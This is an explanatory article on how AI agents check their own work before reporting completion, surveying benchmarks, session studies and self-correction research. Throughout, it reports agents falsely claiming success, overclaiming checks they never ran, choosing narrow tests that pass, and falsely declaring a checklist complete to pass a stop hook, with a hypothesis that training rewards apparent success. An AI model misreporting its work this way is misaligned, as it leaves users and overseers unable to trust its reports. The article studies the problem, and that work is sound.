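# Self-verification by AI agents before they report that work is done

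## What a completion report claims and how an agent can check it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, using tools and reading the results. Agents edit code, change customer records and operate other software. They usually finish by sending the user a completion report, which states what the agent did and whether the task is done. Self-verification is any check that an agent makes or starts on its own result before it sends the report.

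The check matters because the person who set the task often has not watched the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that on long programming jobs, the report often becomes the main account of what changed for the developer and any agent that takes over.

### The agent loop

Suppose a billing program charges customers once a month, on the day of the month they signed up. A customer who joined on 31 January should next pay on the last day of February. The program adds one to the month, gets 31 February, carries the extra days into March and charges the customer on 3 March. A developer tells an agent, "Customers who joined on the 31st get charged in March instead of February. Please fix the dates."

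The agent then works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The instruction goes into a prompt, the text that the model reads. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If it requests a tool call, the software around the model carries out the call and adds the output to the prompt as an observation, and the model responds to the longer prompt. In the billing job, the agent opens the date function, rewrites it so that a nonexistent date becomes the last day of the month, runs a script to correct the charges already waiting in the database, and runs some tests. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, in this case "Done, all tests pass."

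The loop stops because the model wrote a closing message. Nothing in the basic cycle compares that message with the files or the database, though a developer can add a comparison. Anthropic's guidance for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a "Stop hook", a script that blocks the agent from finishing until a check passes, but Claude Code overrides the hook after eight blocks in a row.

The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions, memory and stopping rule. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages, its actions and their results in one run. The environment state is the condition of the files, databases, programs or screens that the agent works on, which here means the code on disk and the rows of scheduled charges. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference between the trajectory and the environment state with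 a flight-booking agent. The trajectory may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

Researchers who measure agents add an evaluator, a benchmark test that checks whether the task was done and that the agent does not see. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes the evaluator as a function R\*(x, s), where x is the instruction and s is the environment state. It equals 1 if the state satisfies the task and 0 if it does not. The function does not take the completion report as input, so an agent can score 0 and report the failure accurately, or score 1 and misdescribe what it did.

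Evaluators make mistakes too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of simulated robot benchmarks, distinguishes between passing an execution that does not fulfil the instruction and failing one that does. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking problem that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The billing developer has no evaluator, and may learn whether the completion report was true only when the charges go out.

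### The four claims in "Done, all tests pass"

When an agent reports that a task is done, it claims that it understood the task, that its actions took effect, that the result is correct given that understanding, and that it ran the checks it names. Any one of these claims can be false even if the other three are true.

A completion report claims, first, that the agent understood the request. The company's rule is that a customer pays on the sign-up day, or on the last day of a month too short to have it. An agent might take the rule to be "one month after the previous charge". For a customer who signed up on the 31st, both rules give a charge on 28 February. In March, the company expects a charge on the 31st, but the agent's version charges the customer on the 28th and does so every month after that. Yang and colleagues describe a more obvious misunderstanding from real development work.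 A user wanted an error message to appear in a particular card on the screen. The agent edited a similar list on the settings page and then reported that the message would show in the card.

An agent can also carry out an action on the wrong target. The billing agent's script may print "12 rows updated" after connecting to a test copy of the database, so the live charges still fall on 3 March. In another case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the work to a shared repository and reported "Done". But it was supposed to update a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), which tracked the contributor's own copy of the repository and so didn't receive the changes.

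The agent also has to check the result. If it wrote 28 into the code as the last day of February, the edit took effect, but the program is still wrong in a leap year. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark of the interfaces through which agents operate robots, makes the general point that an agent needs to check the whole task even when feedback shows that each action succeeded. In a software example collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a plugin, started it against a mock client (a stand-in for the real program) and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

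Finally, "all tests pass" is a statement about past events. It is false if the agent ran only the tests for the date function, and misleading if it edited the code after running the full set. An agent can also overstate what a check found. Yang and colleagues report a run in which the agent filtered a code-checking tool's output down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and announced "All clean." The line showed only that the tool had run and changed nothing, and a later check found an error in the files.

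### What each kind of check can test

An agent has roughly four ways to check its work, and they cover different claims. It can reread its answer and its trajectory, run tests, inspect the state of the environment, or give the work to a critic, which is either a separate model or a fresh session of the same one.

| Check | Task understood | Actions took effect | Result right | Named checks ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
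| Rereading | Partly | Only as far as earlier outputs show | Visible slips | Yes, from the trajectory |
| Tests | Only if somebody else chose the expected values | For the copy under test | For the inputs covered | A fresh run makes up for a missing one |
| State inspection | No | Yes | For the records inspected | Only if the run left a log |
| Critic | Partly, by a second reading of the instruction | Only with tools | Partly | Yes, if it receives the trajectory |

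Rereading is the weakest check in the table for most purposes, but it settles whether the agent ran the tests it names, because the commands and their outputs are already in the trajectory. The agent can also catch the hard-coded 28 by rereading. It can't tell that the script changed the wrong database if nothing in the script's output showed this.

A test runs the program on an input and compares the result with an expected value, both chosen by whoever writes the test. If the billing agent writes its own test, it will probably expect 28 February after 31 January, and the test will pass. If it adds a test for the following month, it will expect 28 March, and that test will pass too, because the expected date comes from the same misreading as the code. Tests also reveal little about the waiting charges, which are stored in a database that the tests may never touch. To check those, the agent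 has to query the live database for the next charge date of every customer who joined on the 31st.

A critic is useful mainly because it reads the instruction again. In its teaching material, Anthropic separates the feedback loop that runs throughout a task (tests, a build, screenshot comparisons) from a final check in a fresh context window, whose verdict is "not colored by the assumptions that produced the code". A critic that sees "fix the dates" without the first agent's reasoning might ask what happens in March, or it might assume the same rule the first agent did.

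Luo and colleagues give a real example of an agent using two of these checks. The agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler accepts only valid proofs, and produce the compiled file. It wrote a full proof, which was its candidate solution, meaning the first complete result in a run that could be graded as it stands. It then compiled the proof and listed the files. The compiler rejected line 13, and the listing showed no compiled file. The agent fixed the faulty step and ran both checks again. This time the proof compiled without an error and the file was there, so the agent stopped. The result passed the benchmark's evaluation.

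That check found the error. A false pass occurs when a check finds no error in a wrong result, as with the test that demands 28 March. Luo and colleagues call this a "missed error" and distinguish it from a check that gives no usable answer, such as one that times out, and from a false alarm, which reports an error in a correct result. The false pass is the dangerous one for a completion report because it gives the agent apparent evidence for a false claim.

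### False success, overclaim and honest failure

A false success is a claim of completion that the environment state contradicts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card, when the database has no record of either.

An overclaim is a claim about work performed that the agent's own trajectory contradicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. This is an overclaim even if the delivered work is faultless or the file was irrelevant, because Smyth and colleagues consider only whether the agent did what it reported. They distinguish overclaims from omissions, where the agent skips part of the work and does not mention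 it.

In an honest failure, the agent does not complete the task and says so in its report. One of Advani's examples is "I'm unable to apply that override"; passing the customer to a human agent also counts. In the billing case, the agent would report that the function now works but that it had no permission to change the waiting charges, so the developer would know that those charges were still a problem.

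Errors in completion reports have no standard names. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, uses "overclaim" for any claim of success on a failed attempt, referred to here as a false success. It uses "underclaim" for the opposite mistake, when the agent reports failure on an attempt that succeeded.

A single report can be both a false success and an overclaim. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting risky behaviour in agent trajectories, includes a run with a planted false report. The user asks the agent to email a meeting agenda to the participants. The email tool returns the status "failed" and a message that the connection to the mail server timed out. The agent then tells the user that the email has gone out to everyone, although it was never sent and the agent's own record shows the failure.

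By contrast, the billing script printed "12 rows updated" from the wrong database. If nothing in the record pointed to the mistake, the report was false but sincere, in the limited sense that the agent had no contrary evidence to report. A reader can tell these two cases apart using only the trajectory and the environment state. The reader doesn't need to know whether the agent meant to mislead, and the agent's behaviour may not reveal it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, considers agents that report success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the state of the task, or they may report success as a default way to exit, and their behaviour alone cannot show which.

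The record neither supports nor contradicts some claims. For example, when the agent reported on the plugin that had started against a mock client, it had no evidence about whether the plugin would start in the real program. Yang and colleagues treat such a claim as unfaithful because it goes beyond the evidence, but they note that missing evidence does not by itself make a claim false.

### Ordering the checks by new information

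Every check compares the work as it is with the work as it should be, and it can add new information about either one. Checks can be roughly ordered on this basis.

The weakest check is for the agent to reread its own answer. When a model revises an answer using only the question and its own output, this is called intrinsic self-correction. In the billing job, the agent would be looking at the same code again with the same idea of the rule. Catching an overclaim is the exception, since the evidence is already in the trajectory. The next weakest check is a critic without tools. It has no new facts about the database, but it provides a second reading of what the developer wanted, and a different model may make different mistakes.

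Tests that the agent writes itself are the first step that brings in external feedback, which is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a database reading or a person's answer. Running the code produces new information, but the expected value still comes from the agent. Luo and colleagues count checks as verification from this step on, because they require the agent to actively obtain external evidence, so a remark that the code "looks correct" does not qualify.

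Querying the live database can reveal cases that the agent's own tests miss, because it can return rows the agent did not think of, such as a customer who joined on 29 February. Tests that the company's developers wrote earlier can provide both an observed result and someone else's idea of the right answer to compare it with. If one of those tests expects a charge on 31 March, it will expose the misread rule that every earlier check missed. The developer's answer to a direct question ("Should these customers go back to the 31st in March?") settles the point.

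The order ranks checks by the information they can add, and a careless query may well be less useful than a careful rereading. The agent also has to use the results. In the email case from *HINTBench*, the error message was already in the record when the agent wrote its report.

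## How often agents report success when the work has failed

Advani counted false successes in two benchmarks whose evaluators check only the environment state. In most settings, false successes made up a large share of the failures, though that share depends heavily on the kind of task and on which runs the count includes.

### False successes in two benchmarks

The first benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants a flight changed or an order returned, and the agent has tools that read and write the company's records. Advani took 9,876 runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, covering eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

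Advani searched the agent's closing message to the customer in each failed run for word patterns. "Successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human" counted as honest failure. Advani classed messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, as ambiguous. The method is crude ("your request has been declined" would match a success pattern), but a person who read 200 of the labelled runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels and confirmed 92 of the 100 labelled false successes.

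| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are percentages of failed runs, not of all runs. Advani's text gives the retail figure as 48%. In airline and retail together, agents falsely reported success in 601 of 5,826 runs, or about 10%. A customer would probably care more about the share of success claims that are false, which was about 12% in those two domains if every successful run also ended with such a claim.

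False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30 to 35% of those of the two Claude models, and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which could have helped it catch these failures. Advani read the reasoning behind its false successes and found that the model had not looked up the state. The reasoning instead contained arguments for why the action should have worked, followed by the decision to inform the customer.

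Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, consists of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. The agent finishes by writing a status, "success" or "fail", to a database, so there is no closing message to interpret. Automated tests then check what changed in the apps. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status.

The 75.8% figure comes from a selected part of the data. The full release has 8,190 runs by four agent designs, and Advani dropped two of the designs because they never wrote "fail", whatever the outcome. Including their failures would raise the figure. Advani also dropped the 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. The two remaining designs account for 1,042 of these, and counting those as failures with no claim of success would lower the figure to about 49%. The models are also old (GPT-4o,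 GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so 75.8% is a poor guide to current agents. It does show that false success isn't limited to customer-service agents that end with a polite line, or to cases found by Advani's word patterns.

The AppWorld counts also show that the reliability of a success report depends heavily on how often the agent fails. The two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and roughly seven in ten of those reports were false, compared with about 12% in airline and retail. Much of the difference is because the older agents failed far more often. If an agent reports half its failures as successes, its success reports are still fairly trustworthy when it rarely fails, but they are close to useless when it fails most of the time.

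False success was most common on the easiest AppWorld tasks, at 88.2% of failures, and fell to 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure, which suggests that the first group stopped too soon. They typically made a series of reads, such as fetching the list of payments several times, then reported success without making any call that changed anything. An agent could catch some of these errors by rereading its own trajectory, since a task that requires a change can't be done if the record contains no write.

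Agents can also violate procedures in runs that pass. Advani cites a study of the original tau-bench in which Cao and colleagues found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks or invented communications, in 27 to 78% of the runs scored as successes. Advani's false successes include none of these runs, because their final state was right.

### The telecom exception

Only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes. The telecom tasks involve troubleshooting a device, and the simulated customer can check its state independently. If the agent says mobile data is working again, the customer can look at the phone and reply that it isn't, which gives the agent external feedback before it closes the conversation. In airline and retail, only the agent can change the records, and the simulated customer has to rely on what the agent says.

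This is a plausible reason for the low figure, but Advani presents it as a hypothesis. The benchmark has only one domain of this kind, and it differs from the others in more than who can see the state. For example, the agents completed 89% of the telecom tasks and 78% of the rest. The word patterns may also have lowered the figure, because they are weighted towards refunds, orders and reservations and would miss a sentence like "your data should work now". But they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the share would still be only 21% if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success. Isolating the cause would require running the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can inspect the device and once with a customer who can't.

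### What developers objected to in real sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories in which developers worked with coding agents, either in a code editor or from the command line. Most of the sessions come from chat histories that developers had saved to public repositories between September 2024 and April 2026, and the rest come from developers who had agreed to public logging.

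Real sessions have no evaluator, so Tang and colleagues counted an episode of "misalignment" only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 identified 29,896 possible episodes in the sessions, each with quotations. A second pass by the same model rejected almost half of them as unsupported, in some cases because the developer had not complained, and in others because the agent might have done the supposedly missing work outside the log. Two reviewers read 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

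The researchers then had the model label each episode with one or more of seven symptoms. Inaccurate self-reporting, which mostly means claiming success or readiness too early, appeared in 22.58% of episodes. It was the third most common symptom, after violating an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). In over a quarter of the inaccurate self-reporting episodes, the agent claimed to have met a condition set by the developer when the log showed it had not.

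The 22.58% is a share of complaints, equal to about 3,640 episodes. If each occurred in a different session, 18% of sessions would contain one. The real share of sessions with a detected episode must be lower, because some contain several. But the method also misses cases, because developers don't object to a false report if they believe it or if they notice the problem and quietly fix the code.

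In one session, a developer asked the agent to re-verify a numbered task "in full and item by item" (translated from Chinese) and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation checklist and the code and had carried out "executable verification". It concluded that all 10 items were in place and that the feature was functionally complete. In the next message, the developer reported that adding an extra IP address had failed because the database had no column called extra_ips.

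Tang and colleagues list the cause as undetermined. The agent may have run checks that gave a false pass because they never tried to save an extra IP address. Or it may not have run everything it described, which would also make its report an overclaim. The developer would have received the same message either way.

Of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49% and without pushback in 2.99%. Much of this gap comes from the study's definition of an episode, which requires a developer to object. Mistakes that the agent caught and repaired before anyone noticed would usually be missing from the data.

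Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment per developer message fell, while inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of that misalignment. False reports therefore did not necessarily become more frequent. Some of the rise in share may also reflect a change in the mix of sessions, because self-reporting complaints are more common in command-line sessions (26.66% of episodes, against 20.36% in editors), and those sessions are concentrated in the later months. The rise is not statistically significant within either group alone.

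Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In some of the worst sessions it describes, agents claimed approval from review agents that had not given it.

### What each percentage counts

| Evidence | Figure | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advani, airline and retail | 45–48% | Failed runs |
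| Advani, telecom | 3% | Failed runs |
| Advani, AppWorld | 75.8% | Failed runs with a written status, two agent designs |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected |
| Transluce | Around 2% | All sessions, severe cases only |

These numbers measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. None of them measures how often agents misdescribe the work they did, which is the subject of OverclaimBench and developers' own honesty tests.

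Benchmarks are best for finding false successes that nobody noticed, because the evaluator knows what the final state should be, but their tasks are artificial. Both of Advani's benchmarks give the agent a fixed set of tools and a task with a checkable end state, and Advani leaves open whether the results extend to web browsing or open-ended programming. Session logs cover real projects with real consequences, but they reveal a false success only if somebody noticed it and said so. They also overrepresent people willing to publish their chats.

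People who use agents heavily set tasks that no benchmark covers. They can discover weeks later that work reported as done had failed, and they can ask the agent about it. Their accounts can't show how often this happens, because nobody has sampled their tasks or counted the ones that went well. The accounts are more useful for suggesting why agents make false reports.

### The apparent-success hypothesis

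The most detailed account of this kind is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He draws mainly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and describes agents that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model acts as if it were trying to appear successful, sometimes at the expense of doing the work well.

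Greenblatt suspects that the cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader cannot easily check the work, an attempt that skips the hardest part and presents the rest attractively may score as well as a complete one. An attempt that visibly fails at the hardest part, or admits skipping it, may score worse. Over many rounds, the model would learn to leave out the parts most likely to expose a failure, without saying so.

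In one of Greenblatt's examples, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make it possible to interrupt the program at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program calling the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually implemented the conversion, it said it had not.

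In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new development machines and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. When asked, the agent readily explained that the script had failed.

Greenblatt says that when a model has falsely reported success, asking it "did you complete the full instructions?" typically gets an immediate and accurate no. So the information needed for an honest report was available to the model. But the question may have prompted it to re-examine the work, so its answer doesn't show that it had already identified the failure when it wrote the false report. Greenblatt is unsure whether it had.

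He also noticed that the agents tended to skip the parts that were harder and that a program could not easily check, as his hypothesis predicts. A model that isn't capable enough would probably do much the same, because it would get stuck on the hard parts, and he concedes that he often can't tell the two explanations apart. Lack of ability is a less convincing explanation for an agent's failure to report what it skipped, at least when it can describe the gap as soon as somebody asks.

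He also found agents reluctant to test a whole program from end to end, even when asked. They preferred narrow tests that were almost sure to pass. He guesses that failing tests were correlated with low scores in training, so the model learned to avoid seeing them while still appearing to test thoroughly. He thinks poor engineering taste is probably part of it too. If he is right, a long list of passing tests in a completion report may partly reflect which tests the agent chose to run.

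This evidence supports the description better than it supports the explanation. Greenblatt did not train one model with a careless grader and another with a strict one and compare their reports. The AppWorld results are also hard to explain mainly by recent training, because GPT-4-Turbo and LLaMA-3 came before most of the heavy reinforcement learning on long agent tasks. False successes still made up at least two-thirds of the failures that Advani counted for each model in that benchmark. Earlier training on human ratings might have rewarded confident answers in a similar way, or the models may have learned from ordinary text that work ends with an announcement that it is finished.

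He also gives agents very difficult jobs and lets them run for long stretches without supervision. He expects far less of this behaviour when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary software. The higher share of complaints about self-reporting that Tang and colleagues found in command-line sessions is consistent with this, since developers tend to delegate larger tasks there. However, those sessions also involved different agents.

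Greenblatt thinks much of the problem may be temporary. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost gone. Both estimates are for tasks as demanding for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. He expects the behaviour to last longest on work that even human experts can't check quickly.

### Reflex or pursuit of reward

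Some critics accept that agents behave this way but deny that they are seeking anything. They think the false report is a reflex that training made likely and that the model repeats whether or not it achieves anything. Researchers can distinguish a reflex from the pursuit of reward by telling the model that the user reads every changed line and is annoyed by flattering summaries. A model pursuing approval should then stop overselling its work, because overselling would lose it approval, while a model acting on reflex should continue.

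Those who hold this view say that a model will agree that the user wants a plain account, explain why, and then oversell its next piece of work. Greenblatt's experience fits this. He instructed the model to be thorough and to resist its bias towards stopping early, but it often stopped early anyway.

Other behavior he saw looks more flexible. When he ruled out one reason for stopping, the model tended to find another, such as a nonexistent time limit or a need to leave something for "future work". It made these excuses to AI reviewers, but if a human user even hinted that something was missing, it was far more likely to do the work. A single fixed habit would not vary like that, though several habits, each tied to different circumstances, might.

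The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Redwood Research's essay attributes a large part of the behaviour, perhaps most of it, to "a kludge of motivations" that did well in training, and Greenblatt doubts that the model is deliberately working towards a single goal. There may also be no sharp line between a learned habit and the pursuit of a goal. The more varied the training tasks are, the more a habit has to adapt to its circumstances to score well, and the more it resembles the pursuit of a goal.

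The difference affects how much to expect from a check. If the false report is only a reflex, a specific question asked before the agent reports should recover most of what it left out, because the model has no tendency to evade the question. If the model is pursuing the appearance of success, it will treat the check as one more thing to pass. Greenblatt's experience gives some support to both explanations. The agent usually answered honestly when he questioned it directly afterward. But he also set up a stop hook that would not let the agent finish until it declared that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist, and the agent sometimes declared this falsely.

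## Reviewing an answer without new information

When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it usually answered accurately, even though he gave it no new information about the work. If that worked in general, a scaffold could tell every agent to review its result before reporting. Researchers have tested this kind of review since 2023, mostly on questions with known answers, where they can count how many answers the review corrected and how many it made wrong.

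### Answer, critique, revise

Intrinsic self-correction usually takes three calls to the model. The model answers the question in the first, criticises its answer in the second, and uses the criticism to write a new answer in the third. Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) repeats the critique and revision several times. Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) replaces the open-ended critique with specific verification questions. In the billing job, one question might be "What date does the function return for 31 January in a leap year?"

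*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of GPT-3.5 reviewing its own answers, with different results. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 friends, and the bags cost $2 each. The model subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18. The next prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model said it had made a mistake and corrected its answer to $24. But it misidentified the mistake, saying it had "incorrectly stated" that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is what the question says.

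In the other problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly worked out that he spends $2.50 a day, or $75 over 30 days. It then got the same review prompt, which is worded as if there were problems to find. It wrote that it had made a mistake here too, and changed the right answer to a wrong one.

### When a review raises accuracy

Three numbers determine whether a review helps. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the review, b the share of those right answers that the review spoils, and c the share of the wrong answers that it fixes. A fraction 1 − b of the right answers survives, which contributes a(1 − b) to the final accuracy. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, and the review fixes a fraction c of them, which contributes (1 − a)c. Accuracy after the review is therefore

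a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Suppose 80% of an agent's initial answers are right (a = 0.80), and review spoils 5% of the right answers (b = 0.05) and fixes 15% of the wrong ones (c = 0.15). Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.79, even though review is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. This is because most answers were right to begin with. Out of 1,000 answers, review spoils 40 of the 800 right ones and fixes 30 of the 200 wrong ones.

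The review breaks even when its gains equal its losses, so (1 − a)c = ab, or

c/b = a/(1 − a)

At an initial accuracy of 50%, c only has to match b. At 80%, c has to be four times as large as b, and at 95%, 19 times as large. So a review that helps a weak model can harm a strong one, even if it is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both cases.

If the model reviews its answers repeatedly and b and c stay the same, accuracy approaches c/(b + c), which is 0.75 in this example, regardless of where it starts. Each round closes a fraction b + c of the remaining gap, so accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.79, then to 0.782, and so on. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a limit of the same form and tests it directly on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model first answers at several chosen levels of accuracy, and repeated review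 brought all of them to the same final level. In real reviews the rates aren't perfectly constant, because the errors left after one round are probably the hardest to notice.

### Accuracy before and after review in 2023

Huang and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The models reviewed their answers once or twice and decided for themselves whether to keep them. The figures are percentages of right answers.

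| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
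| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No model finished with a higher score than it started with on any test. Some of the drops are too small to mean much, because Huang and colleagues gave every model except GPT-3.5 only 200 questions per test, and 100 for HotpotQA. GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 84% to 83%, for example, amounts to two questions. The large drops for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are well beyond what chance would explain.

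GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time on GSM8K. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues think it did so badly on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look relevant, so a prompt that casts doubt on the first choice pushes the model towards another one.

The wording of the review prompt affected accuracy. After one review, Llama-2 scored 43.5% on GSM8K with the default prompt and 58% with "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." With that milder prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's score fell by only one question in 200. But none of the prompts tested on these two models raised accuracy above that of their first answers.

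### How earlier experiments produced gains

RCI and Reflexion, two methods from 2023, had shown sizeable improvements on these same tests. Huang and colleagues reproduced the improvements and found that they came from the rule for stopping. The experimenters compared each answer with the correct one and ended the review if the two matched. A right answer could never become wrong, so b was zero and accuracy could not fall. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. When it had to decide for itself whether its answer was right, its accuracy on the same test fell to about 40%. A model that guessed at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer would also have improved under the stopping rule.

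An agent has no answer key, but if the developer has supplied tests that specify what the code should do, it can use them as a reasonable substitute and stop when they pass. Gains from this external feedback are real, but they are weak evidence of the agent's ability to judge its work by rereading it.

Other gains came from a weak first prompt. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all of them, while the critique prompt asked which ones were missing. Madaan and colleagues reported that coverage of the concepts rose from 44% to 67% after review. When Huang and colleagues explicitly told the model in the first prompt to include "ALL" of them, coverage was 81.8% before any review. Applying the Self-Refine review to those answers lowered it to 75.1%. The equivalent for an agent would be a final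 checklist that mentions a requirement for the first time. The agent may well do better work after reading it, but putting the requirement in the task would have been simpler.

A similar problem affects some results on social bias. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B questions that can elicit stereotyped answers, and used review prompts such as "please do not rely on bias or stereotypes". On questions about age, the share of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87%. But none of the questions gave enough information to decide, so the right response was always that the answer is unknown. A prompt that made the model more cautious would raise its score even if the model hadn't detected anything wrong with a particular answer. When Liu and colleagues separately asked the model to identify the stereotyped group,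 self-correction made it worse at this for four of the six kinds of bias tested.

Some comparisons also gave the reviewing model more computation. One round of the usual procedure uses three model calls, so a fair comparison would let the model answer three times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared self-consistency with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer scored 76.7%, the debate scored 83% with nine responses, and a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

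Agents can't always choose among several attempts by vote, because two correct code changes will rarely be identical. But they can start the task again from scratch, so a developer deciding whether to pay for a long review should compare it with a fresh attempt.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A failed review could mean that the model didn't notice the error, or that it noticed but couldn't repair it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured the ability to find errors and the ability to correct them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or tracking objects as people swap them, and marked the first mistake in each. In one solution, the model dropped "hypochlorite" halfway through sorting four words.

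People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the exact step of the first mistake, or correctly found none, in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2 did so in about 25% of cases when checking its own solutions. When the researchers had a model reason about each step separately, it wrongly flagged more of the solutions that contained no mistake. They suspect that each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If so, a longer review tends to raise b along with c.

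For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The model rewrote that step until it got something different, then completed the solution from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with between 5% and 22% when the model restarted from a randomly chosen step. The researchers conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck, though more than half the wrong answers on every puzzle stayed wrong even when the model was given the location.

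The researchers also point out that the benefit depends heavily on initial accuracy. On the object-tracking puzzle, the repair fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of right ones wrong. At those rates, an initial accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one of 99% would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 87%. The 6.7% figure is rough because it comes from 3 out of 45 solutions.

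### Challenging the answer

A user can also prompt a review by expressing doubt. In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

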